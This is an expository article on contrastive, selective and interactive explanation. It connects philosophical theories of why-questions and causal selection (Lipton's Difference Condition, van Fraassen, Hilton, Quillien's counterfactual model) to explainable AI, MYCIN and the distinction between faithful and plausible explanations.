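# Contrastive, selective and interactive explanation between humans and AI systems

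## What is an explanation, and who gives one to whom?

In the everyday sense, explaining something means answering a question about why it happened. Philosophers have studied explanation for millennia and psychologists for more than half a century. Computer scientists took it up in the 1970s, when they wanted doctors to accept advice from a program, and returned to it in the 2010s, as machine-learning systems began to make decisions that even their builders could not easily explain. This second effort grew into the field called explainable AI. Much of the field starts from three habits of people who ask why. They usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and they often ask follow-up questions. Explanations that suit these habits are contrastive, selective and interactive, respectively. Machines explain decisions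 to people, and people also explain tasks and mistakes to machines.

### Causes, texts and acts

The word "explanation" has several meanings. Suppose that Elizabeth opens the door of a stuffy room. The heat, her discomfort and the working hinge all helped cause this, and some philosophers would call that set of causes the explanation, even if nobody ever puts it into words. The sentence "Because she was hot", a diagram, and the act of telling somebody who wondered are explanations too. The philosopher Hochstein quotes a finer division by Carl Craver, which adds the mental act of working out the causes.

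Philosophers disagree about how central communication is to explanation. Michael Strevens has compared studying how scientists communicate to an astronomer studying atmospheric distortion, which is worth understanding so that one can see past it to the stars. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) reply that communication accounts for much of what philosophers have said about explanation itself. They still hold that "because" reports a causal dependence, but they argue that many marks of a good explanation, such as brevity, follow from one party trying to tell another something useful.

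The communicative sense matters in practice for AI because a machine may hold a complete record of what led to a decision while the person affected still does not understand it. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that showing a lay user a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything. He follows the psychologist Denis Hilton, who observed that "to explain" is a three-place verb: someone explains something to someone.

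The explainer gives an explanation and the recipient receives it. Either may be a human or a machine. The event or decision being explained is called the fact, and the alternative the recipient contrasts it with is called the foil. Recipients often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than let Michael do it". "Because she was hot" answers the first well enough, but it doesn't help a recipient who wonders why she opened the door rather than turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

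When a bank's AI system refuses a loan, the refusal is the fact to be explained. The foil, the outcome the applicant compares it with, may be simply an approval, the approval a neighbour on the same salary received, or the one the same bank gave the applicant last year. If the foil is the neighbour's loan, salary cannot explain the difference because both earn the same. If it is last year's loan, the explanation must be something that has changed since.

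The applicant's existing beliefs also matter. People have a mental model of the systems they deal with, which is a working picture of how those systems behave. An applicant who thinks the bank looks only at income will learn something from "your existing debts are too high", but one who already knows that debts count, and how much they owe, will want to know the limit.

### Miller's four findings

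In a 2019 journal article, Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Because they know their models best, they are poor judges of what helps a layperson. He identified four findings that he thought most of the field had missed.

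Explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than some alternative Q, called the foil, even when they mention only P. Not every philosopher accepts that all why-questions have an implicit foil. A machine may have to guess the foil, but an explainer who knows it can leave out whatever P and the foil have in common.

Explanations are also selected, in that people pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. For example, the causes of a bouncing ball coming to rest go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why the ball stops. Miller stresses that certain biases influence which causes people pick.

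Miller's third finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is that citing a statistical regularity helps the recipient less than citing a cause, although truth and likelihood still count. Suppose somebody draws a red ball from a bag and asks why this ball is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is true and makes the colour certain, but it doesn't explain how the ball came to be red. "Somebody painted it" does. The same statistic is a good answer to the question of why a red ball came out of the bag, because the contents of the bag did cause that. Miller also describes a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam and is told that most students scored about 50%. The student would want to know what brought the marks down, and ideally what brought down their own.

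Finally, explanations are social. An explainer passes on knowledge in an interaction and adapts it to what they think the recipient believes. The interaction can be non-verbal, as when a user asks a question by clicking on part of an image and the system responds by highlighting something.

Miller chose works for their currency and relevance, and most of the evidence in them concerns people explaining things to people. He extends it to AI partly on the basis of de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. There is also some direct support from a series of user studies in which Lim and Dey found that "Why not...?" was a common question to put to applications that react to their surroundings. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also concludes that why-questions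 call for contrastive, selective and interactive answers, but it relies on Miller's review, so it adds little independent support.

### What makes something a cause

If causes matter more than probabilities, it helps to have an exact way to tell a cause from a fact that only makes an outcome more likely. Harding and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Learning about the pills might make this outcome less surprising to someone who knew little else about him, but the pills did not cause it, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

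That last sentence is a claim about what would have happened, and a structural causal model is a tool for evaluating such claims. It consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. The full definition adds a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, for cases where their values are uncertain.

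Harding and colleagues use a house fire, which needs only three variables. Let R be 1 if the roof is thatched and 0 if not, let D be 1 if there has been a drought, and let F be 1 if the house burns. Circumstances outside the model settle R and D. Suppose that it takes both to start a fire:

F = R and D

In fact the roof was thatched and there was a drought, so R = 1, D = 1 and F = 1. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Setting R to 0 represents giving the house a tiled roof. D stays at 1, the equation now gives F = 0, and the house does not burn. The thatch is a "but-for" cause because there would have been no fire without it. The drought is also a but-for cause, since setting D to 0 while R stays at 1 gives F = 0 as well.

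Now change the equation, so that either condition is enough by itself:

F = R or D

| Equation | As it happened | Set R to 0 | Set D to 0 | Set both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = R and D | fire | no fire | no fire | no fire |
| F = R or D | fire | fire | fire | no fire |

In the second row neither condition passes the but-for test, because the house would still have burned down with only one of them. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined. It would be odd to conclude that neither the thatch nor the drought caused the fire, so they have looked for a subtler notion of "actual cause". The best-known version comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, it lets one run the but-for test while holding some other variable at a value that it may not really have had. If D is held at 0, as if there had been no drought, the house burns down with the thatch but not without it. The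 thatch is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the drought. The definition also requires that the cause and the event both really occurred and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. Rival definitions differ over what one may hold fixed, and they give different answers in harder cases than this one.

With the bank's loan system, such tests are easy to run, at least on the inputs. Someone with access to the program can raise the income figure, leave the other fields unchanged and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. But the test does not show which of several causes to mention, since it ranks thatch and drought equally.

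An explanation can correct the structure of a recipient's mental model without adding a new fact to it. Suppose Bob asks why a house burned. He knows that the roof was thatched and that it hadn't rained, but he doesn't know which of the two causes house fires, and in this case only the thatch mattered. "Because the roof was thatched" cites a fact he already knew, but it is still the best answer because it tells him which causal relationship holds. Halpern and Pearl's formal account of explanation requires the explainer to cite something the recipient did not know, and Harding and colleagues use Bob's case to argue that this requirement is too strict.

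### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can completely satisfy its recipient and still be wrong about what happened. This risk is acute with machines, because one component may produce the decision and another the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which will tend to produce similar explanations with no guarantee that they match the model's reasoning.

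In their worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful account of how the program reached it. Miller, by contrast, allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause when the aim is to win trust. He acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from the recipient's. A judge or a refused applicant would have good reason to object to such an explanation.

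People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not detect unfaithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

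The internal workings of a neural network are hard to interpret. The network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs come out right, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations, so a person who prints them out sees a long list of unlabelled numbers. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe internal states made up of "millions of interdependent values".

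One common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that imitates it, at least for cases close to the one in question. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simpler models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. They can be very useful to experts who know where the approximation fails, but may mislead a layperson who thinks they describe how the system really works.

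A newer approach uses a tool to describe a model's internal state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a language model described as deciding to soften bad news. This description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The paper proposes testing it by intervention, which means using the description to predict what the model would do if something were different, making that change, and checking whether the model behaves as predicted.

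Even so, no test measures faithfulness directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers must use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. They argued that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

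### MYCIN, and explanation in the other direction

The first systems to explain themselves mostly avoided this problem because people had written down the systems' reasoning in advance. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules supplied by specialists. One rule held that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the grounds for an earlier conclusion.

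MYCIN could also explain why something had not happened. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show a user asking why the program had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN looked up the rules that could have led to streptococcus, found one, and reported the clause that had blocked it. The rule required the organism to be spherical, and the program had already established that it was rod-shaped. For drugs, the program kept a record of every criterion that had counted for or against each candidate. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey reproduces its answer to a user who asked why it hadn't suggested penicillin. The program replied that it was not certain that the organism was sensitive to the drug, and that better options were available.

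A user could name both fact and foil by asking why MYCIN had prescribed chloramphenicol instead of penicillin. The program then explained why it had rejected penicillin and offered to explain separately why it had chosen chloramphenicol. Miller would count this as a contrastive question without a fully contrastive answer, since the user had to work out the difference between the two accounts. Clancey found that doctors tended to type questions like "Why ampicillin?", with no foil, and he listed this among the system's unsolved problems. The project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, records simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up before. It also reports that MYCIN could cite a rule but held no knowledge of the medicine that made the rule true, which left students in particular with little to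 go on.

Still, when the MYCIN researchers later surveyed 200 physicians, they found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a computer consultant. Anthony Gorry had gone further in a 1973 essay that impressed the researchers early on. He wanted a program to set out the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct any that were wrong. The doctor would then be explaining to the program and fixing its faulty model of the disease.

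## What does "Why P rather than Q?" ask?

A doctor who typed "Why ampicillin?" into MYCIN might have wanted to know why the program recommended that drug rather than penicillin, or why it recommended any drug at all. Philosophers began to take this kind of ambiguity seriously in the 1970s, the decade in which MYCIN was developed. Their favourite example is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest (a journalist, in some versions) asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton reportedly said he did it because that was where the money was.

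Alan Garfinkel used the story in his 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than lead an honest life. Both men had the same fact in mind but different foils. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Garfinkel's conclusion that the thing to be explained is a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

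### Stress and contrast classes

Speakers can indicate a foil without naming it, by stressing a word. Fred Dretske opened the philosophical discussion with a 1972 paper on contrastive statements, in which stress on one word brings to mind alternatives to that word. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis imagines being asked why he *flew* to Brisbane. He would answer that he had too little time to go by train. His reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane would not help, because he would have had them however he travelled. Gijsbers points out in *Explanation and determination* (2011) that answers carry stress too. The answer to why Adam ate the apple rather than leave it is "because he was *hungry*", while the answer to why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate it is "because *he* was hungry".

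Bas van Fraassen turned such observations into a theory in *The Scientific Image* (1980), crediting an unpublished manuscript by Bengt Hansson. On his account, a why-question has a topic, the fact P, and a contrast class X, a set of alternatives that includes P. It also has a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. The asker assumes that P is true and that everything else in X is false. Like the question about Elizabeth's door, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" has a different contrast class depending on whether the alternative is Adam throwing the apple away, Adam eating another fruit or Satan eating the apple.

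In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had not analysed the relevance relation R. *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* (Khalifa, 2010) summarises their objection as being that any proposition can then explain any topic that is the only true member of its contrast class. If somebody chooses a relation that makes Sutton's star sign relevant to his robbing banks, then on van Fraassen's account his star sign explains why he robs them. Contrast classes clarify which question somebody is asking, but they don't separate good answers from bad ones.

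### Which causes answer the question?

The answer must cite a cause of P, but that isn't enough, because P has many causes and most of them have nothing to do with Q.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions need no special treatment. He took "Why P rather than Q?" to be an ordinary why-question about a compound fact, that P happened and Q did not. Lipton describes a similar account in *Making a Difference* (1993) and calls it the exclusion model. The explainer first explains P on its own, then points out that, since P happened, Q could not have.

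Lewis proposed that the explainer should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened instead. In 1979 he visited Monash University in Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and he explains this by saying that Monash invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. This preference helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would equally have helped bring him to any of the others, so it doesn't explain his choice.

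Lipton's own account requires a difference in what actually happened. In his 1990 version, the explainer has to point to a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" among the things that led up to Q not happening. He called this the Difference Condition, and it closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference for finding causes. Mill's investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one relevant circumstance found only in the first.

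The standard test case is paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, and most of them never do. Suppose that Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones got paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Similarly, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not also invite him. The table compares these intuitive judgments with what each account implies.

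| Situation | Does the cause explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Smith had syphilis | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Smith and Jones both had syphilis | no | no | yes | no |
| Only Monash sent an invitation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monash and Oxford both sent invitations | no | yes | yes | no |

The exclusion model fails when P and Q could both have happened. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it, so explaining Smith's paresis cannot show that Jones had to stay well. When P and Q do exclude each other, the model accepts too many explanations. Monash's invitation helps explain why Lewis went to Monash, and being in Melbourne kept him away from Oxford, so the model counts the invitation as explaining why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, even if Oxford had invited him too. On this model, whatever explains P against one incompatible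 foil explains it against all of them, so switching between such foils could never require a different answer.

Lewis's account goes wrong when the same kind of cause is present on both sides. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, because one man's infection does not damage another man's brain, so it passes the test even if Jones has syphilis too. Similarly, an invitation from Monash would not have caused Lewis to go to Oxford, so it passes even if Oxford also invited him. Lipton considers repairing the account by comparing kinds of cause instead of particular causes. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, then an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too. This correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation when both universities invited him, but it also rules it out when only Monash did, and in that case the invitation is a good explanation.

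The Difference Condition gives the right answer in all four cases. It also accounts for how two people can explain the same event differently without either being wrong. Lipton borrows an example in which a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to stock enough food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, when the rains came. The lack of reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in a country with the same drought but food in store.

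### What the Difference Condition leaves open

Lipton thought the condition was "clearly too simple as it stands", and he listed several problems that he could not solve.

One problem is the word "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. In practice people can usually tell which absence matters, but Lipton had no principled way to pick it out. He also left open how broadly one may describe a cause. A formal invitation from Monash and a friend's casual suggestion to drop in at Oxford are the same type of event under some descriptions but not others. Another question was whether the missing event must be one that would have helped cause Q. A bank's loan program avoids some of these problems, since the income field on one application clearly corresponds to the income field on the next.

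Contrastive explanation is harder when the foil never happened. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, attribute the difficulty to the number of actual histories. The explainer can compare Smith's history with Jones's, but when P rules out Q there is only one actual history, and the explainer has to construct one in which Q happened.

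There may be more than one way to construct the imagined history. In one of Lavelle and colleagues' examples, Clover leaves the milk out of the fridge and it goes off. She normally puts it back, but that morning a phone call about a job interview distracted her. The milk went off because Clover forgot it if the imagined history departs from the real one when she leaves the milk out, or because the phone rang if it departs at the call. They accept both explanations and suggest that the phone call might be the better one.

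Outside philosophers' examples, the two cases being compared normally differ in several ways at once. Suppose the refused applicant has larger debts and a shorter job history than the neighbour who got the loan, but also more savings. The Difference Condition does not settle whether an explanation should mention one of these differences, all of them, or how they balance out. Lipton noted that a fuller account would have to cover both differences that favour the same outcome and differences that favour opposite outcomes.

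Lavelle and colleagues identify a defect in the Difference Condition that Lipton did not list. As he worded it, the condition requires something present in the history of P and missing from the history of Q. But if Daisy's houseplant died because she did not water it, the watering is missing from the history in which the plant dies and present in the one in which it lives. They repair the condition by allowing the difference to be something present in either history and missing from the other. This matters because anyone who can ask "Why P rather than Q?" can also ask "Why not Q, when P?", and when the first question is answered by something's presence, the second is answered by an absence.

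If absences can be causes, then everybody else in the world also helped cause the death of Daisy's plant by not watering it. Lewis was willing to count all such absences as causes and to say that most are merely not worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues use the foil to exclude them. The foil is a living plant in a house that Daisy looks after as usual, where Daisy, not anyone else, waters it. Lavelle and colleagues also test such explanations by supposing that the absent event happened, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the foil comes about. If the plant had a fatal fungal disease, it would have died even with water, so the missing water does not explain its death.

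### Imagined foils and actual comparisons

Lipton suggests that Jones is a stand-in in the question about Smith's health, and that people really want to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had not had paresis. That question is hopelessly vague, because answering it means reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes, and an effect can fail to happen in many ways.

A foil makes the question more definite. Johnson might have lost a race in any number of ways, but there are fewer ways he might have lost it to Christie. Lipton calls this focusing. Comparing two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones, also fixes part of the past, because everything they have in common stays the same, including things the person asking doesn't know about. Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke shows the practical value. A full list of the causes would include many that the engine needs to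 run, and removing one of those would stop the car from working. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to point to the part that needs fixing.

According to Miller, Petri Ylikoski distinguishes two types of contrastive question. The first contrasts an actual outcome with an imagined foil, an incompatible outcome of the same process. "Why is this leaf yellow instead of blue?" is an example, since a leaf cannot be both. The second compares two processes that both took place, such as those that produced a yellow leaf and a blue one. The blue leaf then stands in for a claim about how the yellow one might have turned out. Van Bouwel and Weber further divide this second type into comparisons between objects and comparisons between times.

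The refused loan can prompt all of these questions. The applicant can compare the refusal with an approval, which is an imagined foil, with the neighbour's loan, which is a different object, or with last year's loan, which is from a different time. A system can look up the neighbour's file or last year's, but it has to construct the approval, because it never happened. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis, so people evidently do ask such questions in practice.

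Gijsbers argued in his 2011 thesis that "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" needs two explanations, one of why Smith got paresis rather than staying well and one of why Jones stayed well rather than getting it. Both apply the same generalisation about syphilis. By contrast, "Why did Jones rather than Smith win the essay prize?" needs only one, because a single application of "the best essay wins" explains both Jones's win and Smith's loss. *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) similarly warns against confusing two senses of contrast, and treats the counterfactual alternative as central to explanation.

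If this is right, the paresis cases do not fairly test an account of imagined foils, and half of Lipton's evidence no longer counts against his rivals. The rivals would still have to account for the case in which Monash and Oxford both invited Lewis, which both the exclusion model and Lewis's own account get wrong.

### Is every explanation contrastive?

Garfinkel and van Fraassen thought that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Philosophers call this view contrastivism. Its opponents hold that plain facts can be explained without a foil, and that contrastive explanations are built out of plain ones. Temple and John Carroll, for example, held that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P and, separately, explaining why Q did not happen.

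Lipton's best argument against them is that one can explain a contrast without explaining the plain fact. He went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it does not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it leaves out why he went to the theatre at all. Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, answers with the example of a man who repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and says he is doing it because putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. He may have explained why he prefers the knife to the fire, but nobody would think he had explained why he is stabbing himself.

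Gijsbers finds a way out for opponents of contrastivism in the work of Christopher Hitchcock. On this view, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that either P or Q happened. If we assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, however, Shan doubts that this is still a non-contrastive explanation, since the assumption includes the foil, Q.

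The main argument against contrastivism is that people sometimes seem to ask why without any foil in mind. Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, describes somebody who wants to know why a sample of copper burned green, not why it burned green rather than red. Khalifa replies that this is a limiting case, in which the foil is that P did not happen.

His reply belongs to a wider theory in which explaining is like answering a complaint. A flatmate who has left the dishes dirty may have to account for it, and scientists have to account for their claims when others challenge them. When Copernicus said the Earth moves, his critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift. He answered that the stars were much further away than people had assumed. For Khalifa, a foil is something that a reasonable member of the community could have expected, as the critics expected the stars to shift.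 This excludes silly contrasts such as "Why does 2 + 2 = 4 rather than London being in Asia?". The theory also covers explanations that cite no cause. If somebody throws a bundle of sticks into the air, at any moment more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. That geometrical fact explains why the numbers are not equal, but it does not cause anything.

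The objection to "P rather than not-P" is that it adds nothing to "P"; David-Hillel Ruben called it "a tedious pleonasm". Gijsbers points out that a foil normally makes explaining easier by letting the explainer assume that either P or Q happened, but "either P or not P" is true whatever happens, so assuming it doesn't help. He calls using not-P as a foil ad hoc, although he had done it himself in his thesis six years earlier, for the sake of a unified theory. Khalifa has a partial defence, because on his account there must be some respectable reason to expect not-P before anyone can ask why P. This restricts when the question makes sense, but it doesn't narrow down the answer.

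Chance events are another problem for contrastivism. Lewis held that they have causes, so we can say something about why one occurred. But if an atom with exactly the same history might equally well not have decayed, nothing in that history explains why it decayed rather than not. Only the plain question then has an answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two questions are the same. Khalifa discusses a uranium nucleus that emits a particle against the odds, and says that a physicist can show how such an unlikely event could happen, while scaling back the claim that it did. That seems to answer an easier question than why it happened.

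Gijsbers accepts that someone can ask a non-contrastive question, but thinks it would be a very strange thing to do. Someone who asks why there is a green flame, and refuses to say whether the puzzle is the colour or the presence of a flame, is asking for everything that made a difference, which nobody could supply. Contrastive questions have no complete answers either. In his example, a colleague named Peter falls past an office window, and the question is why he is falling rather than safely inside. The answer could include that he jumped, that he was suicidal, that he never saw a psychiatrist, and that he had distrusted doctors since they amputated the wrong leg, and it could continue indefinitely. Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation that nobody ever gives, and that the two sides disagree only about whether the fragment or the whole should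 be called an explanation.

Shan objects that this leaves the category of non-contrastive explanation empty, and wonders whether the distinction is worth keeping. He also attributes to Gijsbers the view that people usually want both the fact and its cause contrasted with alternatives, but Gijsbers calls it "quite a stretch" to interpret everyday questions that way. People do not normally know in advance which cause they need to hear about. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse my loan?" is in that position, and on either side's view the bank can tell them only part of the reason.

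## How do people choose what to mention?

People routinely and easily choose which part of an explanation to give. When lightning strikes a dead tree and a forest burns, the fire also needs dry leaves and oxygen, yet almost everybody says that the lightning caused it. Psychologists call this causal selection. Lewis (1973) declined to theorise about it, dismissing it as "invidious discrimination", and many philosophers assumed that it reflected little more than the concerns of a particular audience. Woodward (2025) replies in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that experiments have since found regular patterns in it.

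### Comparison with the normal case

In *The problem of causal selection* (1988), the philosopher Germund Hesslow proposed that people select causes by comparing what happened with a case in which it did not happen. To count as the explanation, a factor must be necessary for the event and absent from the comparison case. In his example, a barn full of dry hay catches fire after somebody drops a lit cigarette in it. If we compare this barn with the same barn a day earlier, when the hay was just as dry, the cigarette explains the fire. If we compare it with a barn where somebody dropped a cigarette on bare concrete, the hay explains it. The fire also needed oxygen, but neither comparison selects oxygen because all the barns contained it.

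The requirement that the comparison case lack the factor is close to Lipton's Difference Condition. The requirement also applies when nobody names a foil and the explainer compares the event with what normally happens. If people choose this way, they should mention oxygen wherever it is unusual. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, gives the example of a fire in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, where any explanation would mention the oxygen.

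*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) builds on Hesslow's idea by adding the recipient of the explanation. One of its examples is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the implied foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual justification is that the bomb saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The war between the two countries was also necessary, but nobody mentions it because they would have been at war in either case. If the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, the explanation is instead that the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies in 1945.

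Hilton argued that explanations also follow the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four maxims in 1975. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, and say it clearly. The other two maxims mostly determine which causes people mention. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the recipient needs and no more, so they should leave out causes the recipient already takes for granted. Under the maxim of relation, they should be relevant. If someone asks why the Americans bombed Japan and not North Korea, saying that the bomb saved lives is informative but irrelevant.

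Earlier psychologists had not treated explanation as part of a conversation. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people reason like scientists running a controlled experiment. To find out why John laughed at a comedian, they ask whether other people laughed at him, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether John has laughed at this one before. Hilton accepted much of this but distinguished explaining an event from describing a person. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. In experiments that offered a full range of answers, participants mostly attributed the event to the particular occasion. Hilton thinks they would still call Paul helpful, but his helpfulness does not explain why he helped her this time.

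Hilton had also argued, with Ben Slugoski, that people treat an abnormal condition as the cause, rather than simply one that always accompanies the effect. *Attribution in conversational context* supports this view with experiments on how shared knowledge affects explanations. Unexpectedly, people who closely monitor the impression they make on others were no better at adapting an explanation to what the enquirer knew, and if anything were slightly worse.

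Cheng and Novick (1991) list several accounts of why people call one factor a cause and another a mere enabling condition. The cause may be the abnormal factor, the one that would inform the enquirer, or the one that varies with the effect across the cases under discussion. It is hard to tell from such results which of these people are tracking, because in most everyday examples a single factor fits all three descriptions. Lightning, for example, is rare, is news to the enquirer, and varies with the occurrence of fires. Oxygen may be a misleading example of an enabling condition, because it is almost never absent. According to Woodward, who uses dry leaves as his example instead, Cheng and Novick found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it is always present, and not just normally present.

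### Imagining how things might have gone

*Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2024) presents a way to calculate the comparison, called the counterfactual effect size model. The model ranks factors already identified as contributing to an event. For a forest fire, it would rank the lightning and the oxygen but not the colour of the trees, which did not contribute.

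Quillien and Lucas's account begins with a structural causal model that includes a probability for each exogenous variable. The reasoner uses it to imagine many other ways the situation could have gone, which tend to be both likely and close to what actually happened. Quillien and Lucas use a game to show why probability alone is not enough. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. One ball in ten is green in the first box, four in ten are blue in the second, and the rest are black. She wins only if she draws a green ball and a blue ball, and she does. Two black balls were the most likely result beforehand, but that is an odd result to imagine when asked how her winning round might have gone differently.

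A simple way to combine closeness with probability is to average them. If an event had a prior probability of 0.1 and actually happened, a reasoner who gives equal weight to the prior and to what happened will include the event in 55% of the imagined cases. The weight on what happened is called the stability parameter, and it can differ from person to person.

Finally, the model measures how strongly each candidate cause goes with the effect across the imagined cases. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, defines this measure by analogy with the effect sizes that scientists report. For each imagined case, the reasoner changes the candidate cause, keeps the other background conditions fixed, and sees how much the effect changes. The cause's score is the average of these changes, adjusted for how much the cause and the effect normally vary. If nothing else influences both,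 the score is the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 here means they always occur together or not at all, and 0 means knowing about one doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose a forest fire needs both a spark (probability 0.05) and oxygen (probability 0.99). If the reasoner samples from these probabilities alone, and the spark and oxygen are independent, 10,000 imagined cases should divide as follows.

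| Imagined case | Number | Fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Spark and oxygen | 495 | yes |
| Spark, no oxygen | 5 | no |
| Oxygen, no spark | 9,405 | no |
| Neither | 95 | no |

There is a fire in 495 of the 500 cases with a spark and in none of the others, so the spark's correlation with the fire is about 0.99. Oxygen is present in 9,900 cases, but only 5% of those have a fire, and its correlation is about 0.02. For two independent causes that are both needed, the formula is:

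correlation of spark with fire = √[P(oxygen) × (1 − P(spark)) ÷ (1 − P(spark) × P(oxygen))]

The formula for oxygen is the same, with the spark and the oxygen swapped. Sampling closer to the actual fire makes little difference here. With equal weight on the prior and on what happened, the spark appears in 52.5% of the imagined cases and oxygen in 99.5%, and the correlations become 0.99 for the spark and 0.07 for oxygen. In a factory where sparks are common and oxygen is rare, oxygen would have the higher correlation.

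The ranking also depends on how the causes combine. The next table gives the correlations for Alice's game, again sampling from the probabilities alone, and for a version where either coloured ball is enough to win.

| Rule | Green ball (probability 0.1) | Blue ball (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Either ball enough | 0.36 | 0.88 |

In Quillien's model, the rarer ball gets more of the credit when Alice needs both to win, and the more common ball gets more when either is enough. People's judgments show the same pattern. Quillien tested the model on ratings that Adam Morris and colleagues had collected by asking participants how far they agreed that a player's green ball caused him to win, while varying the share of coloured balls in each box from 10% to 100%. His model fitted the ratings better than every other model he tested when winning took both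 balls, but a few others did equally well when either ball was enough.

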